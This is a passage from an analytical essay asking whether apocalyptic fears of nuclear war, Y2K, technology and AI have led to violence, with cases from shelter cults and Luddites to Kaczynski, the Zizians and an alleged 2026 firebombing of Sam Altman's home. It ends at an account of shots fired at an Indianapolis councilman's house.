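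Americans then argued about whether a shelter owner could shoot neighbors who tried to get in. L.C. McHugh, a Jesuit priest, wrote that a family had the right to defend its shelter by force. No such shooting seems to have happened, and most families never built a shelter.

Many more people joined campaigns against nuclear weapons. The Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament began in Britain in 1958, and in June 1982 about a million people gathered in New York to demand a freeze on nuclear arms. Almost all of this campaigning was peaceful. When campaigners broke the law, they usually blocked roads or trespassed on military bases. In 1980 a small group of Christian activists went further. They entered a Pennsylvania factory and damaged the nose cones of nuclear missiles with hammers, but hurt nobody.

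A few people also used or threatened violence to try to prevent nuclear war. In October 1982 a Canadian group called Direct Action bombed a factory in Toronto that made guidance parts for American cruise missiles. The group had phoned in a warning, but the bomb still injured about ten people. Two months later Norman Mayer, a 66-year-old who wanted a national debate about banning nuclear weapons, parked a van at the Washington Monument and threatened to blow it up. Police shot him dead and found no explosives in the van.

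Both incidents happened when fear of nuclear war was unusually high, as critics of apocalyptic warnings would expect. But Direct Action had also bombed an electricity substation because it opposed industrial development, so nuclear fear was only part of its motive. And two incidents in a year are very few for a cause with millions of supporters.

Some Christians saw the bomb as part of God's plan. In *The Late Great Planet Earth* (1970), the evangelical writer Hal Lindsey read biblical prophecies as forecasts of a Soviet attack on Israel and a nuclear war. He suggested that the end might come within a generation of Israel's founding in 1948, which many readers took to mean by about 1988. The book sold tens of millions of copies. Lindsey's readers had little reason to fight or build shelters, because he taught that Christ would take true believers up to heaven before the worst began. They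 have no known outbreak of violence. His critics worried that such readers would see no point in arms control, but that is hard to measure. Some secular people also warned of an apocalypse. *Secular Apocalyptic Themes in the Nuclear Era* (2012) describes the Society for Secular Armageddonism, a San Francisco group that aimed to make the public aware of "the coming end of the world".

Survivalists, who stored food and often guns for the collapse of society, have a worse record. Most kept to themselves, but one community in Arkansas, called the Covenant, the Sword, and the Arm of the Lord, turned to arson, bombing and murder in the early 1980s before the FBI besieged it in 1985. Expecting a collapse gave its members a reason to arm themselves, but their choice of targets, which included a church with a gay congregation, came from their other beliefs, including that white people were God's chosen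 race.

### Religious groups that went underground

At least three American religious groups entered fallout shelters because their leaders had prophesied nuclear war. These groups are useful cases because their members believed a specific, terrifying prediction about an existing technology and acted on it.

In *When The Bombs Drop*, Balch, Farnsworth and Wilkins (1983) summarize earlier research on the Church of the True Word, which took 135 people underground, 103 of whom stayed for 42 days. They also report their own study of a small Baha'i sect in Montana. Its leader, a chiropractor named Leland Jensen, said that nuclear war would begin at 5:55 p.m. on April 29, 1980. About 150 people in four states planned to take shelter. In the months before, members also taught people in Missoula how to survive fallout, without mentioning their connection to Jensen.

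The sociologists waited in the shelters with Jensen's followers. When nothing happened, some members slipped out, and a large group went to a restaurant, where nobody mentioned the bombs. Jensen reset the date twice, first to May 7 and then to May 22 or 23, with less and less effect. Nearly all his followers in Arkansas, Colorado and Wyoming eventually rejected his teachings. Many members were in debt from building their shelters, and quarrels broke out, including one brief fight. Balch and colleagues report no violence against outsiders.

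The Church Universal and Triumphant was much larger and better armed. Its leader, Elizabeth Clare Prophet, said "ascended masters", among them Jesus and the Buddha, spoke through her. In late 1986 she began to warn of a Soviet nuclear attack on the United States, and later named March and April 1990 as a period of danger. Her daughter Erin Prophet, a former leader of the church, suggests in CDAMM's *Church Universal and Triumphant and The Summit Lighthouse* (2021) that the prophecies may have been connected with a lawsuit the church lost in 1986, which had weakened her mother's authority.

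That year the church moved its headquarters from California to a ranch beside Yellowstone National Park, where members could build shelters. The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that they had dug 45 shelters in the area by March 1990, the largest built for 756 people. Nearly 2,000 members had come from around the country to join the 2,000 already living there. They held two drills that month and spent a night in the main shelter.

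The members were the most clearly harmed. They quit their jobs, emptied their bank accounts and sold their houses, according to Bunk's *The Prophet Who Failed*, and some paid as much as $4,000 for a place in a homemade shelter. Bunk puts the total cost at about $12 million, while CBS News gives $20 million. The Kalispell Daily Inter Lake (1991) reported that fuel tanks at the site also leaked about 30,000 gallons of diesel and gasoline, though Erin Prophet writes that the leak did no permanent damage. About a third of the members left.

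The church also had guns. A court convicted Prophet's husband and another member of giving false information when buying some of them. Separately, men on the church's staff had bought several dozen assault rifles and other weapons in the 1970s. Members kept guns in or near the shelters in case society broke down, but never used them.

The church's teaching may help to explain this. Members believed that prayer could still prevent the war, so they had something to do besides fight. The church also preached nonviolence and told members to pray against the "energies" of evil people instead of attacking them. The authorities acted with more restraint than they would at Waco three years later. They sent inspectors, sued over the fuel leak and briefly revoked the church's tax exemption, which it got back in 1994 after agreeing not to own weapons.

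### What the FBI and Canadian intelligence expected in 2000

Officials wrote down what they expected of the year 2000, so we can check their forecasts against events. Many older computers stored only the last two digits of the year. Engineers feared that on January 1, 2000, these machines would read the year as 1900 and fail, perhaps shutting down power stations and banks. Some preachers connected the problem and the date with the end times. Members of armed militias believed a conspiracy theory that the United Nations would use the failures as an excuse to impose martial law on the United States.

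*Project Megiddo* (1999), an FBI report for American police, assessed the risk of violence around the turn of the millennium. Investigators had found "very few indications of specific threats". But they thought this was a poor measure of the danger, because extremists now tended to act alone or in small groups, which were hard to detect. They had seen some people buying weapons, preparing compounds and looking over possible targets. They concluded that acts of violence to mark the millennium were "just as likely to occur as not". The bureau advised police to study a religious cult's leader above all, and to watch for sudden changes in the group, such as less Bible study and more physical training.

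It is almost impossible to judge whether this forecast was right, because the FBI didn't say how many attacks it had in mind or how serious they would be. A quiet New Year and a single pipe bomb would both have been consistent with it. The three recent killers the report cited as examples also had little to do with computers, and each expected a race war. William Pierce, whose novel about such a war had inspired several murderers, told his followers not to worry much about the computer bug because programmers were fixing it.

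In its own report, finished on December 18, 1999, the Canadian Security Intelligence Service listed three sources of danger: apocalyptic beliefs, a charismatic leader and the actions of the authorities. The beliefs included the conviction that good and evil are at war, that the group is a persecuted elite, and that salvation depends on fighting. The Service considered a leader dangerous if he controlled his followers' daily lives and felt bound by no outside law. It also warned, with unusual frankness for an intelligence agency, that hasty police action could trigger violence, and that each new sanction might confirm the prophecy, make the group withdraw further and so lead to a heavier sanction.

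The Canadians also named five early warning signs. The Church Universal and Triumphant shows how a peaceful group would have scored on them.

| Warning sign | Church Universal and Triumphant |
|---|---|
| More illegal activity, usually to get weapons | Yes: convictions over gun purchases |
| Humiliation of the leader or the prophecy | Yes: a lost lawsuit, then a prediction widely seen as false |
| Move to a rural area | Yes: from the Los Angeles area to Montana |
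| Increasingly violent rhetoric | Partly: more urgent warnings of war, but no call to attack anyone |
| Struggle over the leadership | Yes, in the 1990s |

Police who relied on this list would have had good reason to expect an attack, but none came. We can't estimate from one peaceful group how often the signs are wrong, but violent groups are so rare that most alarms would probably be false.

### What happened at the New Year

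Very little happened in the United States at Y2K. In *Anti-Semitic, Christian Identity Believers Surprised at Result of Y2K*, the Southern Poverty Law Center, which monitors the American far right, reported two notable incidents on New Year's Eve. Unknown culprits toppled an 80-foot electrical tower in Oregon and bombed a transformer in upstate New York. Neither attack caused much disruption, and we can't say whether the culprits had any interest in prophecy. Most extremists stayed at home with their supplies.

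The computers mostly worked too. Militia members had said what they would do if the lights went out and the government declared martial law, but neither happened. We can therefore learn from that New Year how people behave while they wait for a catastrophe, but not how they would have behaved in a real one.

The worst violence connected with the date took place in Uganda, among the Movement for the Restoration of the Ten Commandments of God. Its leaders had taught that the world would end at the end of 1999. When it did not, members who had given up their property reportedly began to ask for it back, and the leaders announced a new date. On March 17, 2000, hundreds of members died in a fire at their church, and investigators later found hundreds more bodies buried at the group's other properties. The deaths fit the Canadian report's warning about humiliation, although a failed prophecy usually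 only breaks up a group. But the leaders attributed their prophecies to visions of Jesus and the Virgin Mary, and the computer bug seems to have played no part.

The Canadian Security Intelligence Service cited an estimate that about 400 of the world's 1,200 active cults expected a catastrophe around 2000. It did not give the source, so the figure may be little better than a guess. If the figure is roughly right, and the Ugandan movement was the only one of these groups to commit mass murder around that date, the rate was about one in 400.

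The people who had forecast disaster carried on in different ways. Cimino (2000), in *Millennialists delayed but not defeated*, reports that Ed Yourdon, co-author of *Time Bomb 2000*, removed passages of the book from his website and said the threat had made people rethink their priorities. Gary North, a Christian writer who had predicted a return to nineteenth-century living, removed that forecast but kept publishing reports of computer glitches. The Year 2000 Institute moved on to the euro and to a date in September 2001. Few people followed them. The public fear had lasted only a few years, and it ended within days because everybody could check its deadline.

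### Did the police prevent the violence?

Officials could reply that there was little violence because they had been watching for it, and some evidence supports them. In early December 1999, federal agents near Sacramento arrested two men with militia connections and accused them of planning to blow up two enormous propane tanks to start an uprising. If the accusation was accurate, the explosion could have killed a great many people. Five days later, prosecutors charged a former militia leader in Florida with plotting to steal explosives from the National Guard and destroy power lines. The SPLC thought that arrests like these may have stopped some bombings.

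The most serious plot discovered that month was Ahmed Ressam's plan to bomb Los Angeles airport. Ressam had trained with al-Qaeda, and on December 14 a customs inspector in Washington State grew suspicious of him as he was bringing explosives from Canada. He chose the date of the attack for its symbolic value and was not expecting the world to end, so his case doesn't support the theory that apocalyptic fear produces violence. It does show that police work around the New Year saved lives.

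Arrests can explain why particular plots failed, but they can't easily explain why so few people had plotted anything. Even if every suspected plot in the SPLC account had been real and had gone ahead, there would have been perhaps half a dozen attacks in a country where millions of people had heard that society might collapse. Surveillance may also have discouraged people whom the police never arrested, but we can't infer how many from the fact that the New Year was peaceful.

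There is some evidence that the FBI's *Project Megiddo* discouraged violence, though that evidence is awkward for the bureau. The FBI wrote the report for police departments but soon released it to the public, and many radical groups took it as preparation for the mass arrests they had been expecting. J.J. Johnson, a former militia leader, wrote, "We have been cornered. We have been ambushed." A few days later he sent an alert to "all units" with news of arrests and infiltration, and told them to avoid illegal weapons and to plan no "offensive" operations or crimes.

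So the report seemed to confirm the conspiracy theory, as the Canadians had warned official action might. Yet the frightened groups hid instead of fighting. The FBI's warning may have deterred them, or they may never have intended to attack unless someone attacked them first. A few emails are not enough to show which explanation is right, but they do suggest that officials took a real risk, since the same fear could have led to violence if the police had started raiding the bunkers.

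Police in Canada raided the bunker of at least one man who had predicted disaster. Reuters reported the raid on December 30, 1999, in a story listed among headlines collected by CESNUR, a research center on new religions. Twelve days earlier, Canada's own intelligence service had warned against hasty action. According to other headlines on the list, conservatives in the United States called for an investigation of the FBI report, and Christian groups protested against it because they said the government was treating ordinary believers as possible terrorists.

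## Attacks on technology before the AI boom

Most people who feared a technological catastrophe never attacked anything. A few of the people who attacked machines, laboratories or scientists did expect a catastrophe, but the Luddites, the best known of the attackers, were fighting over wages and work. As with the six destructive movements, we can't use these cases to estimate the rate of violence among believers, because we started from the attacks.

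### Three kinds of grievance

In *Stop the Machines*, Mauro Lubrano (2025), who studies political violence, sorts hostility to technology into three kinds of grievance. Material grievances concern jobs and exploitation. Ontological grievances concern what technology does to people's sense of who they are, including their ties to one another and to nature. Existential grievances are beliefs that technology endangers humanity's survival. Many of the extremists he describes fear for nature as much as for people.

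Lubrano argues that the most violent strain of anti-technology extremism grew out of existential grievances. Its supporters have given up on regulation and want industrial society to collapse. They include anarchists who fear that a technological elite is building a "prison-society", eco-extremists who fight for wild nature, and eco-fascists who think technology separates a race from its land.

His theory gives critics of apocalyptic warnings less support than it seems to, because an apocalyptic worldview is one of the four features he uses to characterize this extremism. If we call people anti-technology extremists partly because they expect an apocalypse, we can't count that expectation as a discovery about them. The three grievances are still useful for sorting cases, as long as we include attackers who lack the other features.

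### What the Luddites wanted

The Luddites were English textile workers who broke machines, mostly in 1811 and 1812, in the name of an imaginary leader, Ned Ludd. The attacks began in Nottinghamshire, where villagers knitted stockings on frames they usually rented. Knitters' pay was falling, and employers were using wide frames to make "cut-ups", cheap stockings sewn from flat cloth, which women and apprentices could produce with little training. Randall (2006), in *'Engines of Mischief'*, points out that knitters had long used wide frames for other goods without dispute.

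In the first protest, knitters in the village of Arnold removed parts from the frames without doing any damage. According to Griffin's *Luddism, Machine-Breaking and the Swing Riots*, they put the parts in local churches, to hold until the employers behaved better. The employers refused, and in March 1811 a crowd smashed at least fifty frames. That November, Luddites broke into a house at Bulwell after somebody inside shot one of them dead. They destroyed all the wide frames and the furniture but left the standard frames alone. This selectiveness suggests that they did not believe machines would ruin humanity.

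In Yorkshire, croppers, who finished woollen cloth by hand, objected to the machines themselves because shearing frames would eliminate their trade. In April 1812 they attacked a mill at Rawfolds, where two of them died, and later that month Luddites murdered a mill owner, William Horsfall. The state killed far more people than the Luddites did. Parliament made frame-breaking a capital crime, and The National Archives' *The proclamation of Ned Ludd* records that 17 men were hanged at York in January 1813.

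Griffin concludes that the machine-breakers of this period generally objected to how machinery affected their work and their dealings with employers, not to new technology itself. Their grievance was therefore material and came from their own experience. The croppers were also right about what would happen to their trade.

### Were the Luddites millenarians?

In a famous sentence from the preface to *The Making of the English Working Class*, the historian E. P. Thompson (1963) promised to rescue the Luddite cropper and "even the deluded follower of Joanna Southcott", among others, from the condescension of later generations. Southcott was a millenarian prophetess from Devon who attracted thousands of believers in the early nineteenth century. Elsewhere in the book, Thompson placed her followers in the same Yorkshire valley as "Methodist Luddites" and Antinomians, Christians who believed that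 God's grace had freed them from the moral law.

If the Luddites shared these beliefs, critics would have an early example of apocalyptic religion behind an attack on technology. In *E.P. Thompson, Shirley, and the Antinomian Tradition in West Riding Luddism*, Roberts (2021) found only a little evidence that they did. The informer Joseph Barrowclough said that the Luddites called themselves "Godly" and took as their text verses from Ezekiel in which God promises to remove the crown and raise up the low. One magistrate thought he was making fools of his questioners, but another believed him, partly because he seemed too simple to invent such a story. Some Luddite letters also threatened employers with divine judgment, and one writer declared that "we won't only pray but we will fight".

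Roberts thinks some Luddites were probably millenarians or Antinomians, but he does not suggest that most were. Threats in biblical language are weak evidence either way, since ordinary people knew the Bible well and protesters of all kinds borrowed from it. Roberts quotes no Luddite who described the machines as a sign that the world was ending.

Southcott's own teaching was unlikely to lead to violence. According to Lockley (2009, *Millenarian Religion and Radical Politics in Britain 1815-1835*), she opposed political radicalism and encouraged her followers to wait for a messianic figure. Thompson tentatively suggested that radical politics and religious revivals alternated, as people whose hopes had failed in one turned to the other. Historians still argue about this, but if he was right, millenarian belief was more often an alternative to breaking frames than a reason for it.

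### Computers and forests

In the early 1980s a French group called CLODO attacked computers in and around Toulouse. Its name stood for a committee to liquidate or divert computers. Members set fire to the offices of computer companies and in 1983 bombed a government computing center. The group is not known to have hurt anyone, and the police never caught its members.

CLODO's members said they worked with computers and knew how the powerful used them to keep files on people and control them. Many law-abiding people in France had similar worries. A plan to link government files had caused a scandal in 1974, and parliament passed a data protection law in 1978. The group mainly feared losing freedom and agency, and its members did not predict the end of humanity. In a 1983 interview they acknowledged that computers could serve better purposes.

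The Earth Liberation Front (ELF), a loose network of environmentalists, came closer to expecting a catastrophe. It was founded in Britain in 1992 and was most active in the United States from the late 1990s. Its members burned ski lodges, unfinished houses and sport utility vehicles, and attacked plant research. In 2001 they set fire to a horticulture center at the University of Washington because they objected to a scientist's genetic work on poplars. The fire destroyed rare plants that the center was growing for conservation.

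These activists thought that industry was already destroying the living world. They drew partly on scientists' warnings about forests and extinction, and partly on a philosophy that values nature for its own sake. Lubrano would class their grievance as existential, yet the ELF's guidelines required members to take every precaution against harming people or animals. Its fires killed nobody, partly through luck, since arson is dangerous whatever the arsonist intends. But the rule shows that people can believe a catastrophe is under way and still refuse to kill.

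### Kaczynski

Ted Kaczynski, a mathematician who left his university post and moved to a cabin in Montana, had no such rule. Between 1978 and 1995, his bombs killed three people and injured 23, according to Lubrano (2026), *War Against Technology*. The dead were a computer store owner, an advertising executive and a timber industry lobbyist. He also maimed a computer scientist and a geneticist.

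In 1995 Kaczynski offered to stop killing people if a major newspaper published his essay *Industrial Society and Its Future*, and The Washington Post printed it. His grievance was ontological, in that he believed people need to reach important goals by their own effort. He argued that industrial society meets their physical needs too easily and regulates nearly everything else, so they feel powerless and invent substitute goals that never satisfy them.

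He also predicted that if the system survived, it would eventually alter human beings to suit its own needs, and either a small elite or the machines themselves would be in charge. He didn't think reform could prevent this, because the useful parts of technology depend on the harmful ones. He admitted that a collapse would cause great suffering, but argued that it would be worse the larger the system grew, so it was better to bring the system down soon. Torres fears the same kind of reasoning among longtermists.

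Kaczynski's theory was largely his own, though he took much of it from the French thinker Jacques Ellul, who wrote about technology's power over society and did not call for bombings. It did not come from scientists' warnings of extinction. How far the theory caused the violence is also unclear, because Kaczynski wrote in his journal in 1971, years before the first bomb, that his motive was personal revenge.

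Kaczynski's violence was preventive, but he hoped to prevent one disaster by causing another. In this he resembles the catastrophic millennialists, who think the present world must be destroyed before a better one can begin. He hoped that people would then live closer to wild nature but, unlike the millennialists, said he had no illusions about creating an ideal society.

He has become more popular since his arrest, Lubrano told an audience in Washington in 2026, according to The National. Young people who know little about the murders share quotations attributed to him on social media. Few are likely to follow his example, but those who turn to violence have a ready-made justification.

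### From "grey goo" to a parcel bomb

The best evidence that a warning from technologists can contribute to violence comes from Mexico. In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, the American engineer Eric Drexler imagined molecule-sized machines that could copy themselves. He warned that if they escaped control, they might consume every living thing and leave only "grey goo". Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, revived the fear in *Wired* magazine in 2000 and proposed that scientists abandon some kinds of research.

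On August 8, 2011, a parcel bomb exploded at a campus of the Monterrey Institute of Technology near Mexico City. Phillips (2012) reported in Nature News that metal pierced one professor's lung and that another suffered burns and a burst eardrum. The next day, a group called Individualistas Tendiendo a lo Salvaje (ITS), roughly "individuals tending towards the wild", claimed responsibility in a long statement attacking nanotechnology. It had claimed two earlier bombs that year, and it now named five more scientists.

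ITS wrote that nanotechnology could turn the earth into grey goo. According to Gizmodo, the group cited Drexler and Joy as major reasons for its beliefs about the future, and Kaczynski as the inspiration for its tactics. Fox News' *Anti-tech group claims Mexico bombs* quotes the group's prediction that a laboratory error might unleash a "nano-bacteriological war", after which the defenders of nanotechnology would see their mistake. This evidence is unusually direct because the attackers themselves named the public warnings that had influenced them.

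Drexler had by then tried to calm the fear. In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) complained that talk of runaway machines had hampered rational debate, and argued that molecular manufacturing would be simpler without self-copying machines. In a comment on a scientific article, he called the grey goo scenarios "popular fantasies" that had grown out of rather different statements in his book. ITS bombed the campus seven years after the 2004 article. Its members may never have seen the correction, or may have read it and not believed it.

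It is harder to say whether ITS would have been peaceful without the warning, because the group took its ideas from Kaczynski as well as from two technologists. One of the technologists, Joy, had included a long passage by Kaczynski in his article, which he had found in a book by Ray Kurzweil. Joy condemned Kaczynski's murders, and one of the bombs had badly injured a friend of his, but he found the argument hard to dismiss.

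Eco-extremists later attacked targets unrelated to grey goo, which also suggests that the warning was not essential to their violence. Lubrano reports that their targets have included banks, shopping malls and public events, and that in 2017 they sent a parcel bomb to the head of Chile's state copper company. ITS probably chose its early victims partly because of the warning, but the group's hostility to civilization was much broader. Drexler and Joy also had a very large audience, and ITS is the only group known to have cited them to justify bombs.

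### The burning of phone masts

In the spring of 2020, people in Britain set fire to dozens of mobile phone masts because of a rumor that 5G, a new generation of wireless networks, caused Covid-19 or weakened people's resistance to it. Similar fires broke out in the Netherlands and elsewhere. Attackers and passers-by also threatened telephone engineers, some of whom were laying cables that had nothing to do with 5G. The fires are not known to have killed anyone, though one damaged a mast that served an emergency hospital in Birmingham.

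This rumor wasn't based on any scientific warning. Radio waves can't create or carry a virus, and the disease was spreading in countries that had no 5G network. But people were frightened by a real pandemic and confined to their homes. The rumor gave them something to blame, much as Cohn's prophets had told the medieval poor whom to blame for their misery. Surveys that year linked belief in the rumor to support for violence.

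The British 5G mast fires don't fit very well into Lubrano's scheme of material, ontological and existential grievances. The arsonists feared illness, which is not quite a material or ontological grievance, and the fear was existential only for those who thought the network was part of a plot to kill much of the population. Lubrano cites attacks on 5G masts as an example of far-right and eco-fascist violence, but many of the British arsonists seem to have acted on the rumor alone.

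### How many attacks?

The only counts of anti-technology attacks are partial, and different people compiled them for different purposes. Lubrano writes that there is no comprehensive database of anti-technology terrorism because existing databases file the attacks under headings such as "anarchist" or "right-wing". He wants researchers to recode these attacks.

Historians of the Luddites rely on newspapers and letters to the Home Office, which do not always agree. Randall says 50 frames were broken on the first night at Arnold, while Griffin says 60. A Nottingham newspaper reported nearly a hundred frames destroyed in one week early in 1812. Griffin warns that threats and grumbling rarely got into the records, so the known cases are probably only a small part of the opposition to machines.

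The FBI estimated in 2002 that the ELF and the Animal Liberation Front had committed more than 600 crimes in the United States since 1996 and caused over $43 million in damage. The crime count includes minor vandalism and attacks on fur farms, so it greatly overstates the number of attacks on technology. The British phone industry counted 77 arson attacks on masts by early May 2020, but investigators could not establish a motive for every fire.

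Lubrano reports that eco-extremist networks such as ITS have claimed 48 attacks. He includes the 2011 killing of a scientist in Mexico, whom he describes as a nanotechnologist, although ITS called him a biotechnologist. Such claims need checking, because a group that wants to look dangerous has a reason to take credit for other people's crimes. In 2017, for example, ITS claimed the murder of a young woman at Mexico's national university, but a court later convicted her boyfriend.

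### Concessions or collapse

| Attackers | Main targets | People harmed | Main grievance | Source of the fear | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luddites | Knitting and shearing frames, power looms | One mill owner murdered; at least 3 Luddites shot dead, 17 men hanged at York | Material | Their own working lives | Better pay, old trade rules, removal of some machines |
| CLODO | Computer companies, a government computing center | None known | Ontological | Their politics and, they said, their jobs | Disrupting computers used for control |
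| ELF | Buildings, vehicles, plant research | No deaths | Existential, mainly for nature | Scientists' warnings and environmental philosophy | Mostly stopping particular projects |
| Kaczynski | Scientists, executives and others | 3 killed, 23 injured | Ontological and existential | His own theory, partly from Ellul | Collapse of industrial society |
| ITS | Scientists, universities, later many others | At least 2 badly injured; claimed killings | Existential | Technologists' warnings and Kaczynski | Revenge for nature, with no plan for a new society |
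| 5G arsonists | Phone masts, engineers | No known deaths | Fear of illness | Rumor | Removal of the masts |

Three of the six feared for the survival of humanity or nature, if we include the ELF. Kaczynski and ITS also set out to injure people from the start, whereas the Luddites murdered Horsfall only after their defeat at Rawfolds. Critics could reasonably see a pattern in this, though it rests on one man and one small group that copied his tactics, so the two cases are hardly independent.

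None of the six exactly fits the idea of salvation through destruction. Kaczynski comes closest, but he promised no perfect society. Lubrano says that eco-extremists regard civilization as self-destructive and do not see themselves as saviors or revolutionaries. By his account, eco-fascists fit the idea better, because they expect a racial war to cleanse society and restore an idyllic past. But the attack he cites as an example of their recent violence was not aimed at technology. In 2019, a gunman who hated Hispanic immigrants killed 23 people at a Walmart in El Paso, Texas.

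The attackers' aims also affect what a government or employer can do to stop the attacks. In Nottinghamshire the attacks eased when hosiers agreed to raise rates, and resumed when many of them ignored the agreement. Better pay and enforceable trade rules might have prevented much of the violence there. No reform could have given Kaczynski what he wanted. He promised to stop killing people if his manifesto was published, but wanted to keep the right to sabotage property.

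## Violence linked to fear of AI

Critics who say that warnings about AI lead to violence mainly cite a small group called the Zizians and the April 2026 attack on Sam Altman's home. People often mention a shooting in Indianapolis from the same week as the attack alongside these cases. Only the Altman attack has a documented link to the fear that AI will end humanity, and the suspect's lawyer says he was psychotic at the time. Much of the information about these cases comes from police and prosecutors and has yet to be proven in court.

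### The Zizians

Outsiders named the group after Jack LaSota, a blogger known as Ziz, whom the authorities describe as its apparent leader. LaSota moved to the San Francisco Bay Area in the 2010s, hoping to help prevent a disaster caused by AI. She joined the rationalists, a community interested in clear thinking, many of whom share that worry. She later fell out with the community's leading organizations, and in 2019 she and a few friends protested at a rationalist retreat. So concern about AI helped bring some of these people together.

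AI was only one of the Zizians' interests. WHYY's *A year after border agent’s killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges* (2026) describes them as young, highly intelligent computer scientists who appear to share radical beliefs about veganism, animal rights and gender identity as well as AI. They have been linked to six deaths in four incidents.

| Incident | Who died | Criminal case |
|---|---|---|
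| Attack on a landlord in California, November 2022 | Emma Borhanian, a member | Suri Dao and Alexander Leatham charged; trial repeatedly postponed |
| Shooting in Pennsylvania, December 2022 | Richard and Rita Zajko | Their daughter Michelle, a member, charged with murder in June 2026; she has denied killing them |
| Killing of the same landlord, January 2025 | Curtis Lind | Maximilian Snyder charged |
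| Shootout in Vermont, January 2025 | David Maland, a border agent, and Felix Bauckholt, a member | Teresa Youngblut charged with murder; pleaded not guilty; prosecutors seek the death penalty |

According to the authorities, Lind shot Borhanian while defending himself and a border agent shot Bauckholt, so members may not have killed all six people. In February 2026, none of the charges against LaSota was for a killing. She, Michelle Zajko and a third member, Daniel Blank, faced gun, drug and trespassing charges in Maryland, and federal prosecutors had charged LaSota with being an armed fugitive. The federal case was still open in November, when Fenton (2026) reported in *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution* that LaSota would represent herself.

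None of the other four victims worked on AI. Lind had been in a dispute with his tenants over unpaid rent, and when he died he was expected to testify against the people charged with attacking him. The Zajkos were the parents of a member. Maland died during a traffic stop. It is hard to see how anyone could have thought these deaths would make AI safer.

It is unclear how organized the group was. Keays (2026), in *Zizian member tied to border patrol agent killing in Vermont now charged*, calls it "loosely connected". The Pennsylvania prosecutor told reporters he was certain that Michelle Zajko had been in the house and had arranged her parents' deaths, but did not know who had helped her. The three members jailed in Maryland have remained loyal to one another. CBS News reported that when they appeared in court together, LaSota rejected "any notion of protecting me from our codefendants",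 and the other two agreed. But Blank's lawyer has argued that he should not be jailed for the company he kept.

We know even less about the members' mental health. A California court suspended Dao's case to hold competency hearings, but these assess whether a defendant can follow the proceedings now, not the defendant's mental state during the attack.

The connection with AI may be indirect. LaSota's blog drew on abstract theories of rational choice that are popular among people who think about advanced AI, and she concluded from them that one should never give in to threats. Somebody who lived by that rule might respond to an eviction with violence. But the rule concerns how to treat opponents and does not depend on any forecast of extinction, and nearly everyone who discusses these theories handles disputes with landlords peacefully.

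The Zizians look more like the groups Galanter studied, with an apparent leader and members who had cut themselves off from most other people. But there is no good evidence that they expected killing to bring about a perfected world or prevent a catastrophe. They are therefore a poor example of either salvation through destruction or preventive violence, although Abrams cites them in her case against apocalyptic talk.

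### The attack on Altman's home

At about 3:30 a.m. on April 10, 2026, someone threw a firebomb at Altman's home in San Francisco. It started a small fire on a gate and hurt nobody. Police soon arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters. He had allegedly struck the glass doors with a chair and told security staff that he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside.

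Courthouse News' *Suspect accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home* lists eight state charges against Moreno-Gama, including two counts of attempted murder. He pleaded not guilty on May 5, and a judge later ordered him held until trial. The state charges carry sentences from 19 years to life, and he also faces two federal charges, according to Associated Press' *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty* (2026). In July a judge scheduled his preliminary hearing for August 19. At that hearing, prosecutors must show that they have enough evidence for a trial.

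The evidence of motive is much clearer here than in the Zizian cases. *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, 2026) describes a document titled "Your Last Warning" that was found on Moreno-Gama. In it he allegedly argued for killing the chief executives of AI companies and their investors, admitted trying to kill Altman, and asked others to join his movement. He emailed a version to his former college the same day. Court documents quote him on "our impending extinction", and he had written online that the race to build intelligent machines would probably end in extinction.

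The published extracts from Moreno-Gama's writings are about extinction and do not mention jobs or data centers. He might still have had reason to worry about his job prospects, since he worked at a pizzeria and attended community college.

### What psychosis would change

The defense has said since April that the attack came from illness. The defendant's lawyer, Diamond Ward, told reporters that he had a history of autism and mental illness. In Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says*, she accused prosecutors of turning "a vandalism case" into attempted murder. She later told the court that he had sought treatment for psychosis and begun seeing a psychiatrist in February. According to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026), the court heard in July that his diagnosis could qualify him for diversion,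 or treatment instead of prosecution. The defense was not requesting diversion at that point.

Prosecutors reply that the defendant planned the attack for weeks and drove from Texas with a gun and a list of targets. They also complain that the defense blacked out most of the doctor's report it gave them. The judge who kept him in jail accepted that he might be seriously ill, but called him a danger to the public.

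Both sides could be right about the facts, because people with psychosis can plan. The disagreement affects how much we can blame the warnings. Delusions often take their subject from whatever people are talking about, so a man in the same condition who had never heard that AI could kill everyone might have attacked someone else for another reason, or attacked no one.

The order of events would help to show what role the warnings played. If Moreno-Gama believed in the danger for a long time without becoming violent, and attacked only after he fell ill, the illness looks like the trigger, although the warnings would still have influenced his choice of target. If he fell ill first and found the forecasts later, his belief in extinction might be more a symptom than a cause. His lawyer, Ward, supports the first sequence. She told Newsday (2026) that he had been "publicly advocating for peaceful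 measures" against the danger from AI. She has a motive to say so, but his messages on PauseAI's forum are at least consistent with her account.

He seems to have acted without an organization. PauseAI distanced itself from him, and nobody has produced evidence that it knew of his plans. In June, Maxwell (2026) reported in *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* that police were looking for a young woman who had phoned his hotel to ask for a late checkout. This is thin evidence of a conspiracy because she may not have known why he was in San Francisco. His appeal for others to join "his movement" also suggests that he was trying to start one rather than acting for an existing one.

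If the allegations are true, this was preventive violence. Nothing the authorities have published shows that he expected a better world to follow the destruction of this one. He did write to Altman that if Altman survived, it would be "a sign from the divine to redeem yourself". The language is religious, but it refers to Altman's redemption, which presumably meant giving up his work on AI.

Two days after the firebombing, police arrested two other people on suspicion of negligently firing a gun, after someone allegedly fired a shot toward the same property. Negligence does not require intent to hurt anyone, so without more evidence of their motive, we shouldn't count this as a second attack over AI.

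### A councilman's house and a missing activist

At about 12:45 a.m. on April 6, 2026, someone fired 13 shots into the home of Indianapolis city council member Ron Gibson, waking him. The attacker left a note that read "No Data Centers". Less than a week earlier, Gibson had supported a data center in his district, where residents were protesting its effects on the environment and their neighborhood.

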